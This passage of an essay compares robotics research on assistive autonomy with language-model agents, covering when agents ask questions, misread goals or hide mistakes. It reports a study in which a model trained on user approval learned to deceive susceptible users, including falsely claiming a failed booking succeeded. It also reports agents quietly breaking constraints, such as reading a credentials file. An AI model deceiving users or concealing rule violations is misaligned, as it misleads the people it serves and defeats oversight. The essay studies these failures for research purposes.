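People don't consistently overrate or underrate help, though. They rated CodeLlama-34b poorly although it seemed to save them time, much as robot users gave poor ratings to help that worked. But in the Minecraft study, the more useful AI assistant also got the higher rating, and the developers studied by Cui and colleagues adopted an assistant roughly in line with how much it helped them. Anyone who claims that people generally can't tell good help from bad would have to explain these cases too. The mismatches also attract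 more attention than the agreements, because we expect people to like a tool that helps them.

### Training an assistant on approval

A gap between approval and results matters more if developers train a model to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, and it reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. In one setting, it told users it had made a booking when the booking had failed.

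It did so even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, by learning to recognize them and behaving normally with everyone else. Suppose an honest reply earns an average rating of 0.5 from anyone, while a manipulative one earns 0.9 from susceptible users and 0.2 from others. The average ratings are then:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.500 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.214 |
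| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 0.508 |

Training on ratings favors the last policy, although the gain in ratings is tiny. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find about two manipulative ones, while a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see a slight improvement.

The users in this study were language models, some of which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behavior, so the study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often that happens. As remedies, they tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies. Each helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

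Developers could also ask for the rating later. This would probably reveal some of the harm, because people in the Claude conversations rated the assistant less favorably once they had acted on its advice and seen the consequences. It would do little for people who had come to believe something false, since they were still pleased with the conversation afterwards.

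## Where the robotics findings stop applying to language-model assistants

Robotics researchers mostly studied people who could correct a mistake at once, and several of their findings depend on that. People steering a robot arm can usually see the hand start toward the wrong cup and push back within a second. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by reading files, editing them and running programs. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature may not see the result for an hour, and a rating given after the consequences comes too late to change what the agent did.

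| Feature | Typical robot arm | Typical language-model agent | Robotics finding that depends on it | Does it hold for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the user can correct it | Under a second | Minutes or hours | Acting on a guess costs little, because the user keeps steering | Only with frequent checks |
| Form of the input | Many small pushes | A few sentences | Staying close to the input keeps the user in control | Partly, since requests are often incomplete |
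| Possible goals | A short list | Too many to list | Weighing all the goals beats waiting for one | Partly, for steps that suit almost any goal |
| Visibility and reversibility | The user sees each motion and can usually undo it | The user sees few actions, and some are permanent | Users notice bad help and resist it | Often not |
| The user's goal | Settled before the reach | May form during the work | More input makes the estimate more accurate | Only while the goal stays the same |
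| Asking | Awkward with a joystick | Easy | The robot can do without questions | No |

### A hundred decisions between checks

Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of misreading what the user wants at each decision, and these mistakes are independent. The chance that it has made no such mistakes is 90% (0.98⁵) if the user checks the work after 5 decisions, but only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) if the user checks after 100.

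The last column below assumes that each decision builds on earlier ones, so the user has to discard everything from the first misreading onward.

| Decisions between checks | All read correctly | Average share of the work to discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 90% | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 19% |
| 100 | 13% | 57% |

To do as well over 100 decisions as over 5, the assistant would have to cut its misreadings from 2% to about 0.1%. A more accurate model can therefore work alone for longer, but working alone for much longer requires a large gain in accuracy. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because one wrong idea about the goal can spoil many decisions. This makes flawless runs more common than the table suggests, but it also makes the bad runs worse. An agent can catch some mistakes by running tests, though a test won't show that it has built the wrong feature.

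Hindsight optimization's assumption that the true goal will be revealed at the next step is nearly true while a user is pushing a joystick, but an agent working alone may make a hundred decisions before it receives another useful input.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a correction becomes less useful. They removed one piece of information from each task's instructions and sent it to the agent partway through the work, in a casual message like one a forgetful user might write. For one set of tool-use tasks, the table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

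| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal after 30% of the work helped only about a quarter as much as learning it after 10%. These runs lasted 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. A robot hand that has moved halfway to the wrong cup can move back in a few seconds, but an agent has to find and undo what it has already built.

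Gulati and colleagues' own results don't support their conclusion that any clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned of it. Each group in the table also has only 5 to 28 task-model pairings, so the steep early drop for goals is more reliable than any single figure.

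Even a quick correction may not be enough if the model has already committed to an answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one word problem, for instance, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later said how many snowballs he needed and how fast they melted.

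Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the rewording was not the main problem. When the pieces arrived separately, the models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the models became much less reliable, with the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubling.

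Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and rely on those answers in later turns. Long replies made this worse, because a model could treat its own assumptions as something the user had said. A robot makes the same mistake when it counts its own motion as evidence, so that warning from robotics does apply to language models.

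Javdani's robot learned only from the user's inputs, and a rough equivalent in conversation is to repeat the user's messages to the model. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it arrived in pieces. Repeating all the pieces at the end raised the score to 76.6, but in real use the last turn isn't known in advance. Repeating them at every turn raised it to only 65.3. In both cases the model's wrong answers stayed in the conversation, which may be why neither method brought the score back to 93.0.

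All these models are now old, and a simulated user who reveals one fact at a time is unusually unhelpful. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied enough information. But a real user can notice a bad assumption and object to it.

### When a question is worth a minute

Javdani and colleagues argued against having users state their goals aloud because people often can't specify exactly where to put an object or how large a bite to cut, and because earlier research suggested that requiring explicit communication makes collaboration less effective. Their robot could learn more just by waiting for the user's next input. But an agent that has received one message and expects no more for an hour learns nothing about the user by waiting. It can search the user's files for clues, but if the answer isn't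 there, it has to guess or ask.

If an agent is 80% sure it has understood a request and a mistake would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, guessing loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. The agent should therefore ask if a one-minute question would settle what the user meant. With these numbers, it should ask whenever it is less than about 97% sure. In a code editor, rejecting a wrong completion might take two seconds, so guessing at the same 80% confidence loses 0.4 seconds on average, and almost any question would take more time than it saved.

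An agent that decides separately whether to ask each question can ask too few on a long task. Suppose it is 98% sure at each of 100 decisions, and each mistake wastes 30 minutes. The expected loss per decision is 0.6 minutes, so no single question is worth a minute of the user's time, but the expected losses add up to an hour. The agent could instead list ten of its assumptions in one message. Their combined expected loss is 6 minutes, so the message is worth sending if the user can check it in less time than that.

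Asking a question also delays work more when nobody is there to answer it. An agent that stops work while its user is at lunch loses an hour, but it may be able to avoid the delay by continuing with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

Current agents are poor at judging when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 database and programming tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

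| Model | Database, full information | Database, agent must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions themselves. Precision is the share of questions that addressed a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

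Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

The success rates understate how well the models would do in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without help, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. The results are good evidence that agents miss gaps, but they don't measure how often real instructions contain gaps this serious.

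Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because an agent has to look around before it knows what information is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Gulati's results, however, favor learning the goal almost immediately. An agent could do both by asking about an unclear goal first, then exploring without changing anything, and asking its remaining questions before it starts to build, though neither group tested that order.

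Models followed no such pattern when Gulati and colleagues let them ask whenever they chose over 300 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Developers can train models to do better. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking good questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on one of the two kinds of task also helped with the other. *CollabLLM* (2025) presents a more general method, which simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply based on how those conversations turn out. A clarifying question looks worthless when scored alone because it contains no answer, but it can score highly under this method if it leads to better outcomes.

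### Requirements the user hasn't thought of

Asking works only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions omitted something the project turned out to need. An agent could have used the project itself to infer about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

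Their main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so retrying them would usually charge the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this, and asking what they want might not reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project, but the first instruction covers at most two. They tested each model under three conditions: told to treat the instruction as complete, told to treat it as evidence of what the user needs, and given all the requirements in writing. The agent had up to four attempts at each task, and after each failure a simulated user described a consequence, such as a double charge.

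| Model | Literal, first attempt | Inferring, first attempt | Inferring, within four attempts | Requirements written out, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

All eight frontier models in the test did worst when they followed the instruction to the letter, the closest equivalent of direct teleoperation. Reddy's copilot stayed close to the input to help pilots who were watching its effects, but a literal agent gives no such benefit to a user who isn't watching. However, the test favors inference because the researchers made sure each project contained the right answer. In ordinary work, an agent may infer a requirement that the user would reject.

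The agents made poor use of feedback. They fixed 45% of the problems the user reported on the next attempt and another 15% on the attempt after that, but the other 40% remained unfixed after both. Most often, they fixed the reported case but still didn't satisfy the rule behind it. The Minecraft assistant did better, though in a much simpler world. When the person broke one extra block, it removed the whole row. It had trained on thousands of games in which corrections revealed the goal, so similar training might help agents too.

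In these tasks, the requirements stay fixed while the user's understanding of them changes. Sometimes the goal itself changes, because people discover what they want by seeing what they get. Reddy and colleagues designed their copilot partly for desires that are hard to specify but easy to evaluate, and the user only had to say whether the result was a success. When a user has such desires, a quick draft may reveal more about them than a question would. The agent then has to treat the user's reaction as possible new information about the goal. If it assumes that the first message fixed the goal, it can repeat the error of Milli's inferring robot, which kept bringing water after the person had switched to coffee.

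### Work that looks finished

A person can push against a robot arm to correct it only if they see it going wrong. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show how an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed. They removed different kinds of information from the instructions for 48 tasks and ran the tasks with 20 pairings of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

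| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents rarely produced what the user wanted when the goal was missing, and a user would probably notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished just as often but nearly always broke a rule. For example, an agent might read a credentials file it should not have opened and then set the right permissions on a directory, which would look the same as if the agent had never read the file.

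The zero in the last row is a harsh score, because the agents were breaking rules that nobody had told them. A new employee might break them too, but one who was unsure could ask, and the agents seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had answered the questions agents did ask, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't detect a gap has no reason to ask about it. This is a version of Carey's objection that uncertainty can't protect people from a machine that is wrong about how uncertain it is.

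How often agents asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness, the software built around the model. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while those in the other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Whoever builds the harness therefore partly decides how often an agent defers.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies now publish documents that address whether a model should follow a user's literal request or their deeper goal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, is the most detailed on this point. It tells Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content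 changed.

Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the user's final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should mention any others it notices, since the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it doesn't have to fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to do it their way. In both cases, Claude can say what it thinks the user's goal requires without acting on it. A robot arm can't easily do this, because it can signal disagreement only by moving, as in Nikolaidis's bottle experiment.

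This advice could conflict with the scoring in the payment example. An agent that added the retry module and warned the owner about double charges would respect the request but fail the test. Preventing the double charge seems right, because the requested change would cause it and no shop owner wants it. A warning makes more sense for an old bug in another part of the program.

Askell and colleagues tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they don't say how ambiguous it must be. The calculation above suggests that no single level would work, because the same doubt can justify a question before half an hour of work but not before a one-line edit.

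OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for model behavior) and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI gives its respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the reason. A model following these rules would not override a user because it had calculated what would be best for the world, but it would still have to work out what the user meant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a relevant guideline from the Spec, which is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Stating an assumption often requires less effort from the user than asking a question, since the user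 has to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The ban on resisting shutdown resembles the rule that stopped Collier's robot arm when the user let go of the joystick, because neither depends on the machine's estimate of the user's goal. But a user has to notice a problem before stopping the model, and a finished task can hide a broken rule, as in AM-Bench. Users might discover the violation by reading the model's reasoning.

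These documents describe what developers intend, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own that Claude's behavior may fall short of it. The agents in AM-Bench, some of which ran on OpenAI's models, rarely asked about missing constraints despite the guideline on clarifying questions.

### Where the robotics findings do carry over

Inline code completion is much more like steering a robot arm than like delegating a task. The suggestion appears at the cursor, and within seconds the programmer reads it, accepts or rejects it, and types the next few characters. They can see the whole suggestion and delete it if it is wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues, much as Javdani's group did, that clarifying questions interrupt the user and can make the help feel like a burden.

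The findings on preference also seem to apply to language-model assistants. Users of robot arms disliked pushing against unwanted help, and the programmers in the Empower study preferred the assistant that gave them less to reject. In both settings, users feel the burden of bad help immediately. When the burden comes later, people can misjudge it badly, as METR's programmers did.

Steps that suit many goals are still useful when feedback is slow. A robot can cross the table before it is clear which cup the person wants, and a coding agent can read the project, run the existing tests and reproduce a bug before it is clear which fix the user would prefer. In the payment example, reading the records would be useful whatever the owner had in mind, and it would reveal the double charges. The agent can identify such steps without a list of every possible goal, but it should not treat a step as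 harmless if the step changes something.

The strongest reason to think that the findings carry over is that the important distinction is between delegating a task and steering it, and users can do either with a robot or with software. Kim's autonomous group clicked on an object and waited for the arm to fetch it, and CASPER's users gave up the joystick until the robot had finished. Both groups were delegating, like someone who leaves an agent to write a feature. A programmer who watches an agent's edits appear and stops it after the second wrong one is closer to a person using a joystick.

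If so, developers can restore some of the conditions of joystick control by having agents show their work sooner. Adding a planning stage may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan and then carry it out, none completed more tasks on the first attempt, and two met fewer of the requirements. The models often stopped exploring too early and then followed a plan that covered only part of the job. A person who read the plan first might have noticed the missing parts, but only if they knew the job required them and had time to read carefully. More frequent checks also take more of the user's attention. In He's study, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as the number to check doubled.
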